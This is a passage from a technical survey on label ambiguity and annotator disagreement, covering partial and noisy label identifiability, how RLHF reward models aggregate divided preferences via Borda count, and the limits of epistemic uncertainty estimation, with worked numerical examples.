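*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test whether a task has one shared truth or several. It modelled the chance that a given judge accepts a given annotator's label, and estimated how much of the variation in that chance comes from each of several sources. If everyone is aiming at the same truth and some items are hard, most of the variation should be between items. If people hold different but coherent readings, more should come from the annotators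 and from particular pairs of people who accept or reject each other's reasoning. The estimated variances were 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs of people and 0.02 between the annotators who gave the labels.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. Their results support this only weakly. Items varied about four times as much as pairs of people, and the large variation between judges may just mean that some were stricter. Some of the variation between pairs may also come from people approving of their own labels, since the pairs include each person judging their own work. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot prove that several answers are valid, since a shared bad shortcut could also make two annotators agree consistently.

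### When annotators cannot decide

Some annotators differ because they see different answers, and others because they see none. A blurred photograph may lead half of the annotators to say "cat" and half to say "dog", or it may lead half of them to say that nobody could tell. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure for tasks with a "can't solve" option. It is the probability that an annotator calls the item unsolvable or, failing that, gives a different answer from a second annotator who also considers it solvable:

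ambiguity = u + (1 − u) × (1 − Σ p(k)²)

Here u is the share of annotators who answer "can't solve", and p(k) is the share of the remaining annotators who choose class k. The first term measures undecidability and the second measures disagreement. Klugmann and Kondermann also give a rescaled version, in which an even split between the classes always scores 1.

| Cat, dog, can't solve | Undecidability | Disagreement | Ambiguity | Rescaled |
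|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5, 0, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third images have the same ambiguity for different reasons, so a dataset maker should store both terms, not just their sum. Clearer class definitions might help with the second image, while the third probably needs a better photograph. For items with few votes, Klugmann and Kondermann use Bayes' rule to give a range of plausible ambiguity values.

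The measure treats annotators as interchangeable, so it gives a joke that divides readers into two fixed camps the same score as a joke about which every reader wavers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what data would distinguish these cases when people choose between two options. They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. An even split could have any of three causes:

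| Cause of a 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | "Can't decide", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody can decide, so all guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again reveals the camps, although it misleads when the aim is to predict the whole pool. Letting people abstain reveals the guessing. Identifying all three cases requires both methods.

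Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. If two people disagreed on 40% of yes-or-no items, and one person changed their answer on 25% when asked again, lasting differences between people would account for only the remaining 15 percentage points. This assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers a guess and repeats it will seem to have a firm opinion. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary answers per question, far more than most datasets have.

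### Pooled preferences in chatbot training

Preference labels for language models are an important case, because they determine how a chatbot behaves towards people who want different things. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to score responses from these choices, and further training makes the chatbot favour responses with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

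P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of b − score of a))

If 60% of people prefer response a to response b, the fitted gap between their scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the two responses nearly equal or 60% strongly prefer a and the rest strongly prefer b.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or aim. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

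They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here, it is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. Suppose the chatbot can give three responses. High-income students prefer essay tips alone, then tips with a section on grants, then grants alone. Low-income students prefer tips with grants, then grants alone, then tips alone.

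| Response | Borda count, 60% high-income | Borda count, 80% high-income |
|---|---|---|
| Tips only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Tips and grants | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Grants only | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With 60% high-income students, "tips only" wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other responses. "Tips and grants" wins only 40% against "tips only" but 100% against "grants only", so its average is higher and the reward model ranks it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the result is a sensible compromise, but "tips only" would come first if "grants only" were left out of the comparisons.

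Once high-income students make up more than two thirds of the annotators, "tips only" still ranks first. Annotators' choices show which response they prefer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose each high-income student gains 1 point when the grants are left out, and each low-income student loses 20. If 80% of the students are high-income, the average student loses 3.2 points, yet the reward model favours leaving the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

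The match with Borda count is exact only in theory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, which obscures the rule they apply.

### What a distribution of scores recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of one score. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns a probability for each of several score levels. Training makes it likely that a score drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other. In the 60–40 example, four levels are enough to reproduce all the comparisons exactly. "Tips only" gets the top level with probability 0.6 and the bottom level with probability 0.4, while the other two responses have fixed scores in between. The model therefore captures the division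 over "tips only" without any data on people's incomes.

They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses when trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when trained on the harmlessness half and 53% when trained on both. The drop showed the conflict between the two aims, even though the model's input didn't include which aim each comparison was judged on.

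The spread can also make a chatbot more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their score distribution, using the version with score levels, reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The method recovers how divided people are about each response, but not who disagrees with whom. It draws the scores of two responses independently, as if different people had rated them. If someone corrected a typo in "tips only", everyone would prefer the corrected version, even those who dislike both. Independent draws cannot reproduce this unanimous preference when both responses' scores vary widely.

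Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out another problem, which is that the predicted choices stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is doubled, or if a constant is added to every mean. These changes preserve the order of the responses, but a fixed cutoff for "too controversial" would have no stable meaning. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, one for whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. Suppose the standards are 0 and 1. If 84% of ratings for a response exceed 0 and 50% exceed 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% exceed 0 and 50% still exceed 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The added labels improved reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. However, they came from other reward models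 and AI judges, so the scale partly reflects those systems' standards.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two responses cannot identify types of annotators, whereas rankings of three or more can. For example, suppose people split 50–50 on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, or half may rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Full rankings would show whether everyone ranks A second or everyone ranks B second.

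If the dataset records who made each choice, a reward model can also be personalized. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that learns a few shared scoring functions and gives each person a set of weights on them. Once the functions are fixed, very few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that people's own labels are more informative about them than their demographics are.

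### Questions that have answers

One objection is that some labels are plainly wrong. Rome is the capital of Italy even if an annotator answers otherwise, and a hairline fracture exists whether or not doctors see it. Preserving every minority label would also preserve labels that came from random clicking or ignorance. Even a stable difference between people may reflect expertise. Chew and colleagues note that specialists and novices could form two consistent groups, one better informed than the other.

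Plank does not dispute this, and accepts that questions such as whether an image contains a bird have a single true answer. Whether there is a single right answer has to be judged task by task, and sometimes item by item. If annotators withdraw a label when they see it again, it was probably a slip. If they stand by it and can explain it, it was not, but it may still be wrong, as with the fracture that every doctor overlooks. Where an independent test exists, it should determine the answer, and disagreement then measures how hard the question is for people.

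Many tasks have no such test, and replacing human annotators with language models does not provide one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models used as annotators gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples. A precise written rule can give a question an answer it would otherwise lack. For example, if a website bans slurs, it can be a matter of fact whether a comment breaks that rule, even though readers may differ on whether the comment is offensive.

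A single label may also cover both kinds of question. A chatbot either states the eligibility rules for the Pell Grant correctly or it doesn't, and an annotator who prefers the incorrect version has made a mistake. But students can reasonably disagree about whether an answer about essays should mention the grant at all. An annotator who chooses between two responses answers both questions at once, and the dataset records only which response they chose.

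## Whether more data removes the uncertainty

The simplest remedy for a model's uncertainty is to collect more labels of the kind it already has, which works if the competing explanations of the data predict different labels. If two explanations predict the same labels in the same proportions, a million more examples will fit both equally well.

### Candidate sets that vary

The screenplay of a television series lists the characters in each scene but does not match them to faces, so every face in a scene gets the same set of candidate names. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, trained a classifier on such sets from 16 episodes of *Lost*. It misnamed 6% of faces when there were eight characters and 13% when there were 32. The method works because characters share scenes with different people. If a character appears with one person in the first scene and a different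 person in the second, only that character's name is in both sets. If two characters always appeared together, adding more episodes would not show which name belonged to which face.

Cour and colleagues measure this with the *ambiguity degree*, the highest probability, over all inputs and wrong labels, that the wrong label appears in the candidate set with the true one. It is 0 if there are no wrong candidates and 1 if, for some input, the same wrong label always appears with the true one. How much the sets vary matters more than how large they are. With ten classes and one wrong candidate drawn at random for each image, the ambiguity degree is 1/9, or about 0.11. If annotators instead add "dog" to the label of every cat, those sets also have two members, but the degree is 1.

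A classifier contradicts a candidate set when its answer lies outside the set. Every contradiction is an error, but an error stays hidden when the wrong answer is among the candidates. Cour and colleagues prove that the ambiguity degree limits how many errors can hide:

contradiction rate ≤ error rate ≤ contradiction rate / (1 − ambiguity degree)

At a degree of 0.9, a classifier that contradicts 1% of the sets has a true error rate between 1% and 10%.

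Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, work out how many examples are enough. They assume that every input has one correct class, that the candidate set always includes it, and that a perfect classifier is among those the learner can choose from. The learner picks whichever classifier contradicts the fewest training examples. If the ambiguity degree is below 1 and the available classifiers are not too varied, this learner reaches any desired accuracy with enough data. Apart from a logarithmic term, the number of examples that suffices is proportional to 1/θ, where

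θ = log(2 / (1 + ambiguity degree))

| Ambiguity degree | θ | Examples needed, relative to degree 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.051 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 138 |

Learning takes more examples because candidate sets contradict wrong classifiers less often than precise labels do. A classifier with a 5% error rate contradicts one precise label in 20, but at a degree of 0.9 it may contradict only one candidate set in 200. It takes about 1,000 such candidate sets to expose it as reliably as 100 precise labels would. The theorem's factor of 13.5 is higher than this tenfold increase because it comes from an upper bound, so a real dataset may need fewer examples. The logarithmic term also grows with the degree, which raises the bound a little further.

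A few inputs whose labels are always ambiguous barely lower a model's average accuracy. Suppose annotators always label 2% of the images "cat or dog", and the ambiguity degree for the others is 0.2. Cour and colleagues show that the error rate is then at most the contradiction rate divided by 0.8, plus 2 percentage points. However, the model still can't learn from the labels whether any of those 2% shows a cat or a dog.

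### Candidate sets that never separate two classes

Liu and Dietterich also prove that no amount of data guarantees their learner will find the correct classifier if another available classifier makes errors but never contradicts a candidate set. For example, if every cat and every dog has the label "cat or dog", a classifier that calls them all cats fits the labels as well as the correct one does.

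A degree of 1 does not always have this effect. In an example that Liu and Dietterich themselves call unrealistic, a wrong label always accompanies the true one for a certain class, but no available classifier ever confuses the two. Suppose the photographs come with the animals' weights, every cat weighs less than six kilograms and is labelled "cat or dog", and the learner considers only classifiers that never call an animal that light a dog. The problem is then learnable. The restriction on the classifiers provides the knowledge that separates the classes, and a large neural network has few such restrictions.

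Like best-case learning, a common loss studied in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) makes a network confident even when the candidate sets cannot separate two classes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability on the candidates. Each training step raises a candidate's score in proportion to its current probability, so the leading candidate's lead grows for as long as some probability remains outside the set. In a small test with 100 classes and one example with three candidates, the candidate that started highest ended up with all the probability. Zombori and colleagues propose a different loss that preserves the starting ratios between the candidates' probabilities. This prevents the false certainty, but the ratios still come from the network's random starting weights.

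When the data don't settle the answer, choosing one requires an added assumption. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, point out that many distributions can be compatible with the same candidate sets. They choose the one in which the input comes closest to determining the label. Cabannes, Bach and Rudi (2021), in *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates*, give the example of a picture that half of the labels describe as "feline" and half as "orange with black stripes". Their rule gives the label "tiger" with certainty, although a mixture of cats, lions and striped orange cars could also explain the descriptions.

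The rule recovers the true labels if each input has one certain class and that class is the only label present in all of the input's candidate sets. If the classes are also well separated, the 2021 paper proves that the remaining error falls exponentially as the dataset grows. The error falls this fast because wrong candidates drop out quickly. For example, a wrong label that appears in 90% of the sets has less than a 1% chance of appearing in all of 44 independent ones.

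Assuming that one class is certain can make a model overconfident. Suppose a network cannot tell 1,000 images apart, and annotators label 600 of them "cat" and 400 "cat or dog". Because "cat" is in every set, the rule gives "cat" a probability of 100%. But the labels are consistent with any share of cats from 60% to 100%. If 200 of the images show dogs, "cat" is still the best single answer, but the right confidence is 80%. Adding images in the same proportions would leave the rule's confidence at 100%.

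### A recorded share of 0.7

With noisy labels, the missing knowledge is usually the noise rate. Suppose 70% of the labels for some kind of image read "cat", and a random process flipped an unknown share η of correct labels to the other class:

recorded share = η + (1 − 2η) × true share

| Labels flipped | True share of cats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 1.00 |

Every row predicts the same 70%, so more labels only measure that 70% more precisely. Correcting with a transition matrix works for any row but can't determine which row is right. If the error rate can differ between classes, even more explanations fit the data. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a true share of 0.7 is also recorded as 0.7 when annotators mislabel 10% of cats and 23.3% of dogs.

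More data can still improve the predicted class. "Cat" is the majority in every row of the table, and uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers, so a learner can find the best one without correcting the labels. To know how many examples are enough, the learner needs an upper limit on the noise rate, which Diochnos shows how to estimate from data. The method works because a perfect classifier disagrees with exactly a share η of the labels, and every other classifier disagrees with more. But a perfect classifier exists only if the images are unambiguous, as in the last row of the table, so the estimate cannot be used to test whether they are ambiguous.

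*Anchor points*, which are inputs that certainly belong to a known class, can identify the right row even if some images are unclear. If annotators label sharp photographs of cats "cat" 80% of the time, the noise rate is 20%, and the true share for the blurred images is 0.83. With two classes, a weaker condition called *irreducibility* is also enough. It requires that no fixed fraction of one class's images be distributed exactly like the images recorded as the other class.

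If nobody knows which images are anchor points, one can estimate them from the data. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning*, describe methods with and without known anchor points as a search for the smallest transition matrix that can account for all the recorded shares. With two classes and equal error rates, this means treating the images with the most extreme shares as certain. Like the rule for candidate sets, the method therefore assumes as much certainty as the data allow. If the clearest images are only 95% certain and the noise rate is 20%, their recorded shares are 0.77 and 0.23. The method then estimates the noise rate at 23% and turns a recorded 0.7 into 0.87 instead of 0.83.

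Anchor points also give the noise rate only for images that are mislabelled at the same rate. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of sharp images and 40% of blurred ones, and a model uses the average rate of 25% for both. If a blurred image has a recorded share of 0.55, its true share is 0.75, but the model will estimate 0.60. Liu and colleagues prove that when two groups have different transition matrices, a single matrix must be wrong for at least one group, and that the size of the error depends on how much the two groups' matrices differ.

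### Three labels for the same input

Repeated labels can reveal the noise rate without anchor points. Suppose a network cannot tell apart the images in a group of cats and dogs, and half of their labels read "cat". That share fits different noise rates. Half of the animals may be cats, with annotators recognising either animal 70% of the time, or 80% may be cats, with annotators recognising 60% of the cats and 90% of the dogs.

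| Labels for one image | If 50% are cats | If 80% are cats |
|---|---|---|
| One label: "cat" | 50% | 50% |
| Two labels: both the same | 58% | 58% |
| Three labels: all "cat" | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| Three labels: two "cat", one "dog" | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Three labels: one "cat", two "dog" | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Three labels: all "dog" | 18.5% | 19.7% |

Distinguishing the two explanations requires at least three independent labels per image, and several hundred images. The three unknowns are the share of cats and the two error rates. One label per image gives only one number from which to estimate them, the share of images labelled "cat". Two labels give two numbers, the share of images with two votes for "cat" and the share with one, and a third label provides the third number.

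Liu and colleagues use a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s to prove that, for any number of classes, three independent labels per example with the same error rates are necessary and sufficient to find out how often annotators are wrong. Two labels per example are enough to check a forecast of what annotators will answer.

The result has several conditions. The labels alone cannot show which hidden class is which, since swapping the names "cat" and "dog" gives an equally good fit, so one must also assume, for example, that annotators are right more often than not. The labels must also be *informative*, meaning that the transition matrix has an inverse. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops this condition and finds that more labels are needed. The condition can fail for the images that cause the most trouble. If a group of pictures is so blurred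 that annotators answer "cat" equally often for cats and dogs, even thirty votes per picture would not help tell them apart.

The calculation also assumes that each item has a hidden true class, which cannot be tested with three labels per item. Suppose no joke in a collection has a correct label, and the share of readers who find a joke offensive is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the collection. Three votes per joke would have the same distribution as if half of the jokes were truly offensive and readers misjudged 21% of them. With a fourth vote, the two cases would differ slightly, because all four readers would agree on 40% of the jokes in the first case and 39% in the second. Detecting that difference would take thousands of jokes.

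### Substitutes for repeated labels

Most datasets have one label per input, so researchers look for substitutes for the other two. One option is to use the labels of an image's two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three images have the same true class. Liu and colleagues report that this assumption held for more than 99% of images when they measured similarity with a network trained on clean labels, and for roughly 80% when the network was trained on noisy labels. The assumption is least plausible for ambiguous images, because the nearest neighbour of a blurred cat photo may well be a blurred dog photo.

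Features of the image can also serve as extra evidence if they are independent of one another within each class. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by estimating a transition matrix for 30% class-dependent noise. The average error in the matrix's entries was 14.5 percentage points with features from a network trained on the noisy labels, and 3.7 points with features from a method that learned without labels and was designed to keep the features independent.

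*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) shows that tags for two other objects in the same image can also replace two repeated labels, provided that the tags are independent given whether the object in question is present. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) extends the approach to sources that give sets of candidate labels and sometimes omit the true one. If the sources can be divided into three suitable groups, the labels determine the sources' error rates for almost all possible values of those rates.

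Labels from other AI models are easy to obtain, and *InstanT* (2023) applies the three-label theorem to labels that models assign to unlabelled inputs. But Liu and colleagues warn that as one adds more of these labels, some will probably depend on one another because the models were trained similarly. If three networks have learned the same mistake, their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

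Recording who gave each label takes even less effort. Suppose Ana labels 90% of cat and dog images correctly, while Ben has confused the two buttons and gets 90% wrong. Anyone who knows their error rates can learn from either annotator. If the dataset mixes equal numbers of their labels without names, cats and dogs are both labelled "cat" half the time, and the labels are useless. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) calls the general requirement *separation*. Given what is known about the label source, each true class must produce a different distribution of recorded labels. The paper proves that this condition is sufficient for learning and almost necessary.

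Even rough knowledge about annotators can provide separation. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the learner isn't given either annotator's error rate, only that one annotator is better than the other by some margin. Suppose the better annotator labels a group of images "cat" 80% of the time and the worse one does so 60% of the time. If the images showed dogs, the better annotator would be right 20% of the time and the worse one 40%, which contradicts the given ranking. The images must therefore show cats.

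Separation identifies an input's class on the assumption that every input has exactly one class. Suppose a source answers "yes" for 10% of cats, 50% of dogs and 90% of frogs, and the learner knows these rates. Under the one-class assumption, a group of look-alike images that gets 50% "yes" answers must be dogs. Without it, the group could equally be an even mix of cats and frogs. So even if more data is guaranteed to identify the right class, it may not reveal the right probabilities.

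### The bound for credal labels

Wang and Chau do address probabilities. Their theorem concerns the midpoint of the two outputs of their two-headed classifier. It limits how much higher this prediction's average cross-entropy can be than that of the best ordinary classifier with the same architecture:

excess loss ≤ 4 × complexity + 2B √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + optimisation error + L × average width

The complexity term measures how easily the network could fit random noise in n examples. B is the largest possible loss, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and the optimisation error is how far training falls short of the best fit. L is the most that the loss of one prediction can differ between two classes. The credal label "at least 0.7 cat" has a width of 0.3.

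The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the complexity term also shrinks if the network is suitably limited. The last term does not depend on n. Suppose there are ten classes, the network's raw scores stay between −5 and 5, and the bound may fail 5% of the time. Increasing the training set from 10,000 images to a million reduces the second term from 0.33 to 0.03. If the labels have an average width of 0.3, the last term stays at 10 × 0.3 = 3.0.

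This is only an upper limit, and a very loose one in this example. A network that gave all ten classes a probability of 10% would have a total loss of just 2.3. The theorem therefore does not prove that an error remains, but a simpler argument shows that one can. Suppose every image of some kind has the label "at least 0.7 cat". The labels would be the same whether all the animals were cats or 70% were cats and the rest were dogs. Whatever a network predicts, its excess loss will be at least 0.12 in one of these two cases. A prediction of about 0.88 for "cat" minimises the larger of the two excess losses.

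When similar images have different label sets, the sets together can narrow down the true distribution more than their widths suggest. If some images are labelled "at least 0.7 cat", others that look the same are labelled "at least 0.3 dog", and all of them share one true distribution, only 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog fits both labels. The same happens with candidate sets whose ambiguity degree is below 1. The bound doesn't reflect this, because its last term depends on the average width of the sets and not on how they overlap.

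The theorem also assumes coverage, which labels built from a few votes may not have. Collecting more votes per image reduces this problem, but adding more images with ten votes each does not. Even with unlimited votes, a 70–30 image would still have a width of 0.3, because Wang and Chau's construction discards how the votes for the other classes were divided. Removing the last term would require a label that also keeps those shares.

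### Choosing which labels to add

Before paying for more candidate sets, a dataset maker can check whether any class in the existing ones always appears with another. Liu and Dietterich describe such a check for photographs that contain several objects and have one list of labels for the whole picture. For every pair of classes, one counts how many lists include the first class without the second. If all the counts are well above zero, and each object's appearance depends only on its class, more pictures of the same kind will eventually separate the classes. If none of 3,000 lists includes "cat" without "dog", one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of such lists do. Looking for pictures of cats without dogs is then better than collecting more of the same kind.

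Annotators may label sharp photographs precisely but still answer "cat or dog" for every blurred one, so the dataset maker should repeat the count for the kind of image the model is unsure about.

When labels are noisy, a few verified answers can resolve uncertainty that would remain after collecting many more ordinary labels. For the images with a recorded share of 0.7, even a million more labels from the original annotators would not show whether 70%, 83% or all of the animals are cats. Suppose instead that the owners of 100 randomly chosen animals from these images confirm what they are. The verified share of cats would have a standard error of about 0.05 if the true share is 70%, and about 0.04 if it is 83%. A hundred answers are therefore usually enough to tell these two cases apart, and a single confirmed dog would rule out the possibility that all the animals are cats.

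There is no check that settles whether a joke is offensive. If 70% of readers call it offensive, that percentage may be what the model should learn, and asking more readers from the same population will measure it more precisely.

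## Whether a model can detect that it does not know how its labels were produced

Asking more readers whether a joke is offensive helps only if the people who will use the model share those readers' standards. Many datasets combine labels from several teams with different guidelines or habits, and do not record which team gave which label. A model trained on the combined labels can learn exactly how often each label occurs and still have no sign that different rules produced them.

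### Two teams in one pool

Suppose a photo-sharing site wants a classifier that marks images as unsafe (1) or safe (0). Two teams label the training images. They agree on the clear cases, but team A labels every borderline image 1 and team B labels every borderline image 0. The site assigns images at random, 90% to team A and 10% to team B, and stores the labels without team names.

Among borderline images, 90% of the labels are then 1, so a prediction of 0.9 minimises the cross-entropy. With ample data and no memorisation, every member of a deep ensemble learns to predict about 0.9, whatever its starting weights, so the members barely disagree. The standard decomposition therefore counts almost all of the prediction's 0.325 nats of entropy as aleatoric.

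Whether 0.9 is a good prediction depends on the rule that applies once the classifier is in use:

| Rule in use | True probability of "unsafe" | True aleatoric uncertainty | Error of predicting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| The same 90–10 mix | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Team B's | 0 | 0 | 2.303 |

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats. If team B's rule applies, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, so the error is ln 10, or about 2.3. Team B's rule is deterministic, so the noise estimate should be zero instead of 0.325, and the epistemic estimate should be 2.3 instead of nearly zero. The ensemble's output is the same in all three rows.

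*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* would also count this entropy as aleatoric, which is correct for predicting the next label from the same pool. But the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 only reflect how the site divided the work. If it had hired the teams in equal numbers, its model would have learned to predict 0.5.

The right remedy also depends on facts that the labels do not contain. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) draws on a literature review and interviews to distinguish five sources of annotation problems. Two of these are *ambiguity*, where the instructions do not fully determine the label, and *identity*, where the annotators do not match the population whose judgment the dataset maker wants. The site's pooled labels would look the same under either problem. But the remedy is a clearer guideline if the existing one never mentioned borderline images, and filtering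 out team A if only team B resembles the site's users.

### Variation among fits to the same labels

The ensemble's members agree because they all fit the same labels. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, hardly changes this. With 10,000 borderline images, the share of 1s varies between resamples by only about 0.003.

A Bayesian posterior has the same limitation if the model has no variable for the source. It concentrates on weight settings that predict 0.9, and with 10,000 labels the mutual information is about 0.00005 nats.

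Johnson and colleagues demonstrated a related failure with a synthetic probability curve that changes slowly in some regions and quickly in others. With a large training set, both an ensemble and a Gaussian process became confident in a wrong answer where the curve changed quickly. The Gaussian process, a Bayesian method, failed because its prior on the curve's smoothness did not allow for the true curve. One could have noticed the problem in that experiment from the models' poor fit to the data, but in the two-team example the fit is perfect.

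A modeller who suspects the problem can add a hidden variable for the rule that will apply in use. If team A's rule gets a prior probability of 90%, the prediction is still 0.9, but it is now an average of two predictions made with certainty: 1 if team A's rule applies and 0 otherwise. The mutual information rises to 0.325 nats and the aleatoric part falls to zero. This describes the situation much better, but the 90% is the modeller's assumption. Labels from the pool contain no information about which rule will apply later, so adding more of them would not change that probability.

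### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* is meant to output its epistemic uncertainty directly, so that there is no need to train several networks. It outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over label distributions. The outputs (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give the first class a mean probability of 0.9, but the second distribution is far more concentrated around that mean. A small sum of outputs should therefore indicate high epistemic uncertainty.

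It is hard to find a loss function that produces the right total. One common choice averages the ordinary loss over all the label distributions to which the network gives weight. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proved that this loss is lowest when the prediction is completely certain. Suppose nine of ten labels are 1. A prediction that puts all its weight on a 0.9 probability of label 1 has an average cross-entropy of 0.325, while one split evenly between 0.85 and 0.95 has an average of 0.341. Spreading the prediction out always raises the loss, so the best output is a single spike at the observed share, however many labels there are.

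Developers counter this with a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a chosen weight λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and computed the best second-order prediction for each of several values of λ. The table shows each prediction's entropy on a scale from 0 for a single spike to 10.0 for the uniform distribution.

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
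|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With a positive λ in this range, the uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate, but its level depends on λ, a setting that has nothing to do with the coin. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 has about the same effect as throwing away 99% of the tosses.

Bengs and colleagues set two modest requirements. Uncertainty should fall on average as labels accumulate, and it should vanish with unlimited labels. They prove that the first requirement fails if λ is too small and the second fails if λ is too large, but they do not rule out that some values in between satisfy both. One could also lower λ as the dataset grows, but the choice of schedule would then determine the uncertainty.

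Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether some other loss function might work and concluded that none seems to reward a faithful second-order prediction the way cross-entropy rewards a faithful probability. Their theorem covers only two classes of loss functions, but the two-team example suggests a simple argument that covers every loss function.

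Two different beliefs about borderline images can both give the next label a 90% chance of being 1. Under the first, each image independently has a 90% chance of the label 1. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that all the images are labelled 1 and a 10% chance that all are labelled 0. A loss function that compares the prediction with one label at a time has the same expected value under both beliefs, whatever the network outputs. It therefore cannot make one output strictly best for the first belief and a different output strictly best for the second. A loss function that scores only the mean of the predicted probabilities and ignores their spread does not encourage a truthful spread either.

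Bengs and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a second-order prediction is about probabilities, but the training set contains only labels. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the model has.

### Distances and predicted errors

Other methods measure how far a new input lies from the training inputs, usually in terms of the features a network has learned. One version uses the distance to the centre of each class. These scores help catch unfamiliar images, such as an X-ray uploaded to the photo site. But the training set contains thousands of borderline images, so a new borderline image is close to many of them and gets a low score. If the features are held fixed, reversing every borderline label would not change the new image's distance from the training images.

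Some developers train a second model to predict the first one's errors on held-out examples. This can expose systematic mistakes that an ensemble misses. But if the held-out labels come from the same two teams, 90% of the labels for borderline images are 1, so the first model's prediction of 0.9 has no avoidable error for the second model to find.

### What single labels can guarantee

A better method might avoid some of these failures, but Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derived a limit for any method that uses one label per input and makes no assumptions about the data. The aim is to give each new input an interval, with, say, 95% of these intervals containing the true probability that the input's label is 1. Barber assumes that no exact input recurs, which is roughly true of photographs.

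Barber proves that such an interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. As in the X-ray example, one label per image is not enough to tell whether every borderline image has a probability of 0.9, or 90% are certain to get a 1 and the rest a 0, with no visible pattern. An interval built without assumptions has to be valid in the second case too, where each image's probability equals its label.

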